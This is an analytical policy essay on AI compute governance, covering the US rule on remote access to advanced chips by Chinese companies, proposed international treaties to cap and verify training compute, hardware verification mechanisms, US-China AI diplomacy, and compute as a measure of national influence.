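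Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. The United States replaced a plan to ration compute among most countries with a narrower one aimed at China and the places where Chinese companies rent chips.

### How much compute is at stake

In late November 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published estimates of the rule's effect, based on a model of China's compute supply that covers chips inside China and chips rented abroad. In this model, remote access provides about a fifth of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. The newsletter's April estimate was more than a third, which shows how uncertain such figures are.

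Rented chips matter more for frontier training than their share of the total suggests, because they sit in much larger clusters than the chips China makes itself. When ChinaTalk counts only compute suitable for training the most advanced models, the rented share rises to a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s and close to what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk presents its numbers as illustrative.

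About 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s between January and October 2026. Enforcement should be easier with so few sites to watch. However, ChinaTalk infers who the tenants are and could be wrong about some of them.

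Other evidence also suggests that Chinese developers rely on foreign hardware. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese companies. The companies can only rent or smuggle those chips. In an interview with Hindustan Times, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation described the same research as covering nearly every frontier Chinese model, which is a stronger claim. He also mentioned a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand.

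Fedasiuk's remaining evidence is weaker. He notes that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025 although no major AI company is headquartered there. But chips aren't necessarily used in the country where the buyer pays for them.

#### How long the rule could delay China

ChinaTalk measures the rule's benefit to the United States by how much later Chinese companies reach a given amount of installed compute than they would have without the rule. If they would have reached that amount in March but instead reach it in June, the delay in compute is three months. The measure counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips.

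The result depends mostly on the fraction of China's rented compute that the rule stops, which ChinaTalk calls its reach. Uncertainty about reach explains about half of the spread in the model's results. Each additional 10 percentage points of reach delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. If that relationship is roughly linear, stopping half of the rented compute would cause a delay of five to six months, and even perfect enforcement would cause a delay of only about a year.

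Reach in turn depends on the rule's legal scope, how many licences BIS approves, and how much compute leaks to Chinese companies anyway. To take invented numbers, suppose that the rule covers 95 percent of rented compute, BIS licenses a fifth of what it covers, and a quarter of the rest leaks. The rule then stops

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 57 percent

which would be worth a little over six months. If BIS licensed half instead, reach would fall to 36 percent and the delay to about four months. None of these factors is settled yet, and two of them depend on how seriously the government enforces the rule.

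ChinaTalk expects China to be less far behind in capability than in compute. Chinese companies can learn from published work, distil American models or steal their weights. But they still need chips to serve those models to many users, and the 760-chip limit is low enough to restrict that too.

### Ways around the controls

The exception for recommender systems could be very large. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer that it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform. ChinaTalk thinks this is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance runs enormous recommender systems, but it also develops frontier language models, and the same chips can do both. An inspector couldn't learn which job the chips are doing by counting them. BIS would need to see records of the workloads or trust the company's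 account of them.

Another gap is that the rule covers only data centres abroad, so a Chinese company could currently rent advanced chips in Virginia that it can no longer rent in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. American officials can at least inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer, which is harder for them to do in Malaysia.

Companies can also get restricted chips through front companies and resellers. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation, though this doesn't establish that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many chips are smuggled. ChinaTalk reasonably argues that the new rule will regulate some of the same channels through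 which chips are already smuggled.

The rule does not cover China's own chips, except where Chinese designers depend on foreign factories. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause some shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. BIS will probably approve the phone chips eventually, but it has become slow at processing licences, and a long delay can have much of the effect of a refusal.

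Huawei can replace some of the lost compute. The H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than the 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. That difference isn't overwhelming for a buyer who can get enough 910Cs, but Phillips-Robins and Tan expect it to widen because Huawei forecasts slower improvement than Nvidia. The number of chips China can make is probably the tighter constraint, and outside estimates of it differ by a factor of four.

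A reader who commented on *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* raised a more basic objection, that the debate focuses too much on chips. Efficient models, better software and careful deployment can compensate for weaker hardware, so a policy designed around generations of chips could meet its own targets and still fail to preserve a lead. The evidence on algorithmic efficiency supports part of this, but serving a model to millions of people still requires chips, however efficient the software. Hardware controls therefore seem more useful for limiting how widely a rival can deploy AI than for denying it any particular capability.

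### Reversals and legal doubts

Another problem with the controls is that they change often. In under two years, the US government issued the Diffusion Rule, declined to enforce it, allowed sales of the H200 to China, and then restricted chip rentals. In November 2025, BIS (2025) also suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. A data centre takes years to plan and pay for, so investors must guess which policy will apply when it opens.

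Two of these policies work against each other. Phillips-Robins and Tan calculate that the January 2026 rule could allow sales of up to 2 million H200s to China. In nominal processing power, that is more than all the rented frontier compute that the November rule is meant to restrict. The government can reconcile the two rules by refusing licences, and it has been strict about some of them. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned every application without action.

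In its announcement of the November rule, BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Commerce Department, which has to enforce the rule, apparently didn't write it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government. ChinaTalk isn't sure the rule will be enforced, partly because of events at Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down during an unresolved scandal over chip diversion and espionage, and the board reinstated him under pressure from President Trump about a week after the rule came out. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a middle path more likely than either deal-making with China or strict enforcement.

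The rule may also be open to challenge in court. A data centre that already owns its chips now needs permission to rent them out, which looks much like regulating a service, though BIS presents the rule as a logical extension of controls on physical chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new law to regulate such services. A company that sued could also cite BIS's own advice from 2009 against it.

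BIS went further by reinterpreting its existing rules. Since 2023, those rules have required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. BIS now says this always covered data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the compute, and it has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Data-centre operators who relied on the older advice have good reason to feel misled, so some may be less willing to cooperate.

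### China and the countries in between

Fedasiuk argues that China should not retaliate against the rule. In his view, retaliating would suggest that the rule had hurt China, when Chinese officials maintain that no smuggling takes place and that Chinese AI companies don't depend on foreign compute. This forecast comes from someone who supports the rule, and governments often retaliate against measures they consider hostile even when the measures do little damage. ChinaTalk suggests that President Xi might not mind the rule. One plausible reason is that companies that can't rent Nvidia chips abroad have to buy more from Huawei, which helps China build its own supply chain.

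The effects on the five newly listed countries are more immediate. An American cloud company can keep bringing chips into Johor if the sellers report the shipments, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. The rule therefore favours American owners even when neither company has a Chinese customer. It also gives governments in the region a reason to improve their oversight, because BIS will consider that oversight when it reviews licence applications. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

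Such cooperation could make the controls much more effective, because local officials can visit data centres that BIS usually can't. But CSIS's warning about the Diffusion Rule's middle tier applies to these countries too. They bear much of the burden of a rivalry between two larger powers and have no formal say in the rules. If the conditions on American chips change every year, some buyers will look for a second supplier, even one whose chips are worse.

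Washington also offers friendlier terms to some partners. Pax Silica, a US-led accord on supply chains for chips and AI, treats its members as suppliers and trusted customers rather than only as risks. India is a member and isn't among the five countries that now need licences. Fedasiuk thinks that India's main obstacle is its electricity grid, and that the United States will still want assurances that Chinese companies aren't training models on chips in India.

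## International agreements that would limit or monitor compute

No international agreement limits or monitors compute, but researchers have drafted several in detail, mostly modeled on nuclear arms control. Unlike export controls, which restrict countries that never agreed to them, such an agreement would also bind the governments that wrote it, and each would want proof that the others were complying.

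Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023. Most would regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The proposed thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP and are generally lower than those in national laws. They propose a network of national AI safety institutes that would audit every model above a threshold and could pause its development if the risk was unacceptable.

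### A cap on training runs

The simplest design is a treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted in 2023. It sets two thresholds for the FLOP used to develop a model. Above 10^21 FLOP, developers must follow safety rules, which could include security requirements and outside audits. Above 10^24 FLOP, states must ban the model for civilian and military use. GPT-3, from 2020, used about 300 times the lower threshold, and GPT-4 used about 20 times the upper one.

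States would report the size and location of their own large clusters and promise to negotiate over inspections and an international agency to enforce the treaty. As Scholefield and colleagues note, members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold as algorithms improved.

Each member would gain the others' restraint, an emergency hotline and a loosely worded promise to share the benefits of safe AI. Members would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action against themselves. A state could also leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. The draft sets a precise limit but leaves most of the harder work of checking and enforcing it to later talks.

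### Access to chips as the reward

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives states a more concrete reason to join. Its title refers to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states renounced nuclear weapons and kept access to civilian nuclear technology, and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects their facilities.

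Belfield's plan starts with national rules for training runs above about 10^26 FLOP. At first, companies would only have to notify their government, but regulators could later require risk assessments and advance approval, and audit data centres. An International AI Agency would then harmonise the national rules and monitor whether countries applied them. It would also promote research and share benefits.

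A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries an incentive to comply. A country could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules, so a state that stopped complying would lose its supply. Within each country, a company that refused oversight could not build up a large stock of chips. The agreement would begin with a chip registry and later add random audits and on-chip security features.

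Finally, the United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint public-private project. Belfield expects the largest training run in 2030 could take 2 × 10^29 FLOP and 5 gigawatts of power, which almost no company could afford alone. He thinks a joint project would be safer and more legitimate than rival efforts by companies or single states.

Access to chips is a strong incentive for a country that has to import them. It is much weaker for the United States, whose companies design most of them, and it will become weaker for China if Huawei can make enough of its own. Belfield also puts agreements with adversaries last in his plan for the joint project. Until then, countries outside the alliance would depend on a rival bloc for the most advanced AI. He accepts that his plan would make much less sense if scaling stopped working or developers no longer needed huge clusters.

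### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. They think learning to do so could take decades.

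The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only techniques from an approved list. Further training of existing models may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could lawfully train its equivalent from scratch in the same way, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

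The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more than the power or memory of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility. This makes the training limit easier to enforce. If 16 H100s averaged 40 percent of their nominal 16-bit speed, reaching the banned amount would take

10^24 / (16 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds

or about five years.

Limits on compute wouldn't stop algorithms from improving, so the draft also restricts some AI research. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblower protections. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. They hope to keep the ban narrow, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

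The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council. Its decisions need consensus, and either country can veto the technical body that does the daily work. In an emergency, the head of that body can change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The Council also approves surprise inspections, so the rules appear to let either country block one at its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering.

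Members could keep using AI chips under supervision, and non-members would lose access to them. A state that tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to disrupt the project, which seems to allow sabotage or force.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that the United States would give up its lead under one. They accept that an authoritarian government could abuse the monitoring, but they think an unrestricted race would concentrate power even more.

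The United States and China get seats on the Council because they lead in AI and are the two main powers, though no formula determines who gets a seat. The Council might later admit other states with "specific leverage over AI development". A state that wanted a veto would therefore have some reason to build up its AI industry before joining.

### Tradable permits

A government could also limit total compute and let companies trade the right to use it. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, models such a scheme on the EU's emissions market. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs and issue permits for it. The number of permits a developer needed would depend on its safeguards:

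permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Independent evaluations would inform the multiplier, so safety work would directly reduce a developer's permit costs. As a hypothetical example, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8 would need permits for 8 × 10^25 FLOP for a run of 10^26 FLOP, while a careless developer with a multiplier of 1.5 would need permits for 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

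The permits would then no longer fix the total amount of compute. If the average multiplier fell to 0.8, the same permits would cover 25 percent more compute than at a multiplier of 1. That may be acceptable if the evaluations are good, but Scholefield and colleagues found that many experts consider AI model evaluation an immature science.

The regulator would enforce the permit scheme with random audits and rising penalties. If audits caught one violation in ten, the penalty would have to be more than ten times what the company saved by cheating. Because a government can impose such a fine on a company but nobody can impose one on a superpower, permits seem better suited to dividing up compute within a country, or within a bloc with strong common courts, than to restraining rival states. Christoph would spend some of the revenue from permit auctions on audits and testing in countries that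 can't afford them, so those countries would benefit from the scheme.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) discusses "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries cap their total production of compute and robots, auction permits to build them, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Companies would find it harder to avoid paying for permits than to avoid a later tax, because they have to pay before they build. The dividend would spread income, but a small group of owners would still own and control the compute.

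*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes capping only the compute used to run models for consumers, arguing that a cap on all compute would harm research. Such a cap might make AI services more efficient, but it would not limit the largest training runs.

### How a cap would end

Most drafters of these agreements expect to lift the limits eventually, and how they do so affects what people do while the limits are in force. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studied earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when its purpose would be complete. The treaties mostly covered what happens when a state wants to leave early.

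A fixed end date for a cap is easy to verify, but developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend its last years preparing for a surge. Finke recommends a fixed period in which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Members would then raise the cap in steps. A member could leave early in extraordinary circumstances.

He suggests that members give four months' notice before leaving. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and members would need time to respond if an outsider obtained enough chips to catch up. He assumes that members can't switch off each other's hardware, so the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be damage to a country's reputation. A government that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might accept that damage.

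### Four layers of verification

Reputation matters only if others can find out about a violation. The proposals combine several kinds of checks that partly depend on one another.

Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, satellite images, electricity data, tips from insiders and ordinary intelligence work. They want to find existing chips as well as track new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that electricity use can reveal a large cluster but can't show whether it is training AI or doing something else, such as simulating the climate. Nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

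Under such an agreement, states would declare their chips and large training runs. A chip registry and cloud companies' usage records would help inspectors check these declarations. Software can also detect training from the pattern of activity. In one dataset, it identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, but the data came from data centres where nobody was trying to hide anything.

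Inspectors can check these declarations by visiting a site, counting the chips and interviewing staff. Visits need no new technology, but they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. The MIRI draft would give inspectors continuous access to monitored sites until some of the evidence can come from the chips.

In attestation, a protected part of a chip uses a secret key to sign a record of what the chip has done, such as how many operations it has performed. An inspector can check the signature without seeing the model or its data. The H100 has some of the necessary security features, but current versions of these features can't cover many chips working together, as in a large training run.

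Timing a chip's replies could also help verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

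### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari rated twenty hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table lists the main ones, some more than once because they have versions at different stages.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Ready now | Cloud usage records; workload recognition in cooperative data centres; coarse power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; suspension of cloud customers; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
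| Near-term engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers; location checks by software; chip registries; basic attestation with existing security features; controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; attestation of large training runs; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; hardware off-switches; remote disabling |
| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval of training runs; limits on communication built into the chips |

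The tools Ansari considers most useful for a treaty are mostly in the third row. The tools that are ready tend to need the cooperation of a company or a national government, so they suit domestic regulation better. Ansari based these ratings on published work rather than new tests, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

Time is a bigger obstacle than chip space for hardware that counts operations. One design would add 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, equal to at most about half a percent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough of the world's chips have the feature. Over those roughly 5 to 8 years, chip manufacturing could spread to more countries and become harder to oversee.

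Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find later, much as IAEA inspectors rely on seals and records. This seems like the right standard for a treaty, since its members mainly need to know about a violation in time to respond.

The MIRI agreement could start without the unfinished technology because it relies on inspectors at first. But the inspectors would see much more than they need to, and governments might refuse to let them in.

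### A duty to declare large training runs

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on defence and foreign policy, examines this problem using a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain amount of compute on covered chips, and an undeclared run of that size would be a violation. The agreement would not require either country to limit its AI.

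National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would receive narrow reports and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it found a discrepancy, the secretariat could ask for controlled access to a site. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

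A duty to declare training runs would give each country warning of what the other is training. Without that warning, each may launch an expensive emergency programme in response to a rumour. A duty to declare is also easier to accept than a cap on compute, because both countries can keep developing AI.

#### Why more assurance exposes more secrets

Inspection is difficult because a large cluster can train a commercial model one month and do intelligence work the next. To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which sites support national security.

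Arms-control researchers have faced similar monitoring problems with missiles and biological weapons. Missile silos are fairly easy to count from a distance because they are large, fixed and used for nothing else. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor, since a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a weapon, and an inspector in a vaccine factory may learn trade secrets. AI clusters are as visible as silos, but like fermenters they can be used for many purposes.

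War on the Rocks proposes that engineers design monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected country check what data left the site. It is still unclear whether this can work against a capable state. Even a series of yes-or-no reports can reveal how often a company runs experiments, especially to an analyst who combines them with satellite images and hiring data. Better AI would help find violations, but it would also extract more secrets from the same records, including old records that the other side had stored.

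If the two countries share less information, each has more doubt about the other's compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can cite that doubt to demand more intrusive checks, which would expose more secrets. A similar dispute arose in 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, so better seismographs alone wouldn't have settled the dispute. The treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

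#### Why a leader may refuse

The bargain also depends on what each side expects from a lead. If the leader expects a lead of a few months to disappear soon, it loses little by declaring its training runs and gains a warning about its rival's. If it thinks it can turn the lead into lasting dominance, a declaration would only help the rival respond in time. Only the country that is behind would then want the agreement.

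The United States may be in this position. It has a large lead over China in compute, and its chip controls aim to preserve that lead. The more it expects those controls to succeed, the less it has to gain from a duty to declare. The controls might make China more willing to sign, but an agreement needs the US as well. The US would have a better reason to agree if it doubted its lead would last, or if it feared an accident in either country more than losing the race.

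### Chips that both rivals could trust

Attestation could let countries assure each other while keeping more secret, but only if each trusts chips that the other may have designed or made. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how to create that trust. The system it describes puts a small extra processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor can produce verifiable statements about what the chip has done and enforce rules about what the chip may do next.

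Rival blocs could design this processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own version, and the chip would lock down whenever the two versions disagreed. Each bloc might also make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie think the extra cost would be tolerable even if it rose from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price.

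An international body would oversee the factories and test random samples. If it examined one device in a thousand, the chance that it would catch at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63 percent

Examining one in 200 would raise this to about 99 percent. Sampling would be only one of several checks on production.

Aarne and Petrie include guarantees about the balance of power among the ways these chips could support strategic stability, and weigh them against guarantees of sovereignty. The two might conflict, because a rule that stopped one bloc from getting far ahead would have to restrict what it did with its own chips. Protecting each bloc's control over its chips would leave it free to race.

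A balance-of-power guarantee would also need a measure of power. Compute is an obvious candidate, because the chips themselves could count it. But if the agreement froze each bloc's share of the world's compute at signing, both would have a strong reason to buy as many chips as possible beforehand. Negotiating a fixed ratio independently of current stocks would reduce this incentive, though larger stocks would probably still help a bloc in the negotiation.

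### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are far from adopting any of these designs. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The next exchange was due by November, but there seems to be no public report that it took place.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, which is similar but less specific. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no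 written statement after the talks included the agreement on military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

None of these accounts mentions a limit on compute or a duty to declare training runs. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen the same day, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. China wants a larger role in setting international rules, but The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes China's recent proposals as being about open-source AI and help for developing countries. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also took effect on the day the presidents met, and Bessent has said American laboratories must keep their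 lead.

An incident channel could still be useful. Scher and colleagues expect a full agreement to grow out of smaller steps that build confidence and transparency. Two governments that told each other about accidents would get at least some practice at building both, though they would still be some way from opening their data centres to inspectors.

In July 2026, AI company employees asked for tools to pace AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Verification technology would be one such tool, and governments could fund it now without agreeing on a limit. If they wait for a treaty, the hardware may not be ready for another five to eight years, and the treaty would have to rely on inspectors in the meantime.

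## Where compute already serves as a measure of influence

Analysts already rank countries by their share of the world's AI compute, and banks, think tanks and governments often treat a large share as a form of power. This makes compute an informal measure of influence, though no treaty gives a state more say because it has more chips.

### Where the country shares come from

According to the most quoted figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 15 percent. The figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which added up the performance of 500 AI supercomputers by country. Germany, Japan and France, long among the leaders in scientific supercomputing, had marginal shares of AI clusters by May 2025, according to Epoch AI.

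The shares cover only the 500 systems that researchers could find. The largest, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and missing a few sites of that size could change a country's share considerably. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data for its own charts, warned that the Chinese figures should be treated as lower bounds because little information is available about China's computing infrastructure.

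A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, uses customs records and figures for domestic chip production. It finds that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same research. China received 18 percent of the chips but less than 10 percent of the computing power, so counting chips would nearly double its share.

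Customs records cover far more chips than a list of known clusters, but they depend on honest declarations. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute.

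Researchers can also use satellite images and permits to find data centers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites, which held only an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute.

### From a share to a claim about power

Epoch AI wrote that the United States "contains" about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance. MUFG, a Japanese bank, passed the figure on to its clients in *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), but wrote that the United States "controls" about 75 percent of frontier AI compute. It called this a core advantage in a global AI arms race. The change of verb matters because private companies own most of this compute and the government can direct them only as far as the law allows.

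Other rankings use less reliable figures. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks countries by total AI supercomputer power and credits the United States with 39.7 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the total for the whole world at just over 15 million in January 2026. TRG probably counted planned clusters as well as working ones, since the database it used includes both.

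In the Center for a New American Security report *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argues that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have "critical leverage over the rules and norms governing its use". Egan expects the advantages that compute brings in training, research and deployment to reinforce one another. If other countries build their AI industries on American chips and data centres, they will have less reason to turn to China and more reason to accept American terms.

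In this argument, leverage comes from dependence, so Egan recommends that the United States keep the most powerful compute at home or with its closest allies and offer other partners a level below the frontier. She also recommends helping partners get useful AI applications, partly so that they feel less need for frontier compute of their own.

In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) put more weight on where the data centres are. A country that hosts compute can tax it, regulate it and decide who uses it, and its armed forces can run AI without depending on a foreign provider. They want democracies to build data centres together, and say that countries that join will "secure their seat at the AI governance table". This comes close to presenting compute as a condition for having a say, though they propose a loose network of partners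 with no voting rule.

The two arguments can conflict. In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. By Egan's reasoning, the deal gives Washington influence over the Emirates because Washington can stop the supply. But it also gives the Emirates bargaining power once the chips are running on their territory. Egan recognises this risk and wants safeguards to stop the Gulf states from overtaking the United States.

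*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) describes the same issue in terms of international relations. It distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to produce it, and treats that capacity as structural power, the political economist Susan Strange's term for the ability to shape the conditions under which others act. On this view, a country whose citizens all use excellent AI may still be weak if other countries supply it.

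### How compute could bring influence

The clearest way to use compute as leverage is to refuse access to it. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent in early November 2026 after US officials expressed concerns. The American rule on renting chips had not yet come out. This is better evidence about compute and power than most forecasts, because one government's objection was apparently enough to deny a large foreign company hardware it had arranged to rent.

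Hosting other people's workloads gives a government a different kind of leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has already sunk money into the country. It can require the company to take on local partners or keep certain data in the country.

This advantage may fade, though. They also report that computing equipment makes up about 80 percent of a data centre's capital cost, and that companies replace chips and servers every three to six years. A company unhappy with its host could wait until the chips are due for replacement and put the new ones elsewhere. The host would keep the building and power connection, which are valuable while electricity is scarce but are a much smaller part of the investment.

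A host could also threaten to cut off supply. Countries can't stockpile AI services as they do oil, so users would feel an interruption at once. For this reason Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a large host to a member of OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and think that even a single-digit share of world supply could be enough to do real harm. But the threat has to be credible, and a host that carried it out would probably lose future customers and, if it imports its chips, future shipments. Hosting also makes a country a target. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

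The claim that compute gives a country a say over the rules is harder to assess. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that the countries where the leading developers are based have the first claim to set rules, but that countries that host compute will have a substantial say too. But the European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute, and its AI Act still imposes duties on the leading American developers because they want to sell to Europeans. A large market evidently gives a government a say over AI even when it has few chips, though more compute might strengthen the EU's position.

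Compute is useful in alliances because even the United States doesn't have everything it needs. Its electricity grid is under strain and local opposition to data centres is growing, so allies can offer sites and power. Chatham House advises middle powers (countries with some influence, but far less than the United States or China) to trade their specialised strengths for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models or compute. Some of those strengths, such as expertise in a particular part of the supply chain, don't involve owning chips.

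Talent is the weakest of these channels. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say only that hosting compute may help attract researchers. A researcher can use a cluster in another country, as Chinese companies do when they rent chips in Malaysia. Researchers seem more likely to move to employers who can give them a lot of compute, wherever the chips are.

### The companies that hold the chips

Rankings of states leave out the companies that control compute most directly. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter. The EU's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

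These companies decide who can rent their chips. They also choose which countries to build in, which gives them leverage before construction starts. India, for example, offers foreign data-centre operators a twenty-year tax holiday, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate could be worth more than half a billion dollars for an eligible 100-megawatt site.

They think such offers are mostly a waste of public money, because companies care more about speed. In their financial model, each year of delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its roughly $10 billion lifetime value. Typical projects take 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth among the ten countries in the model.

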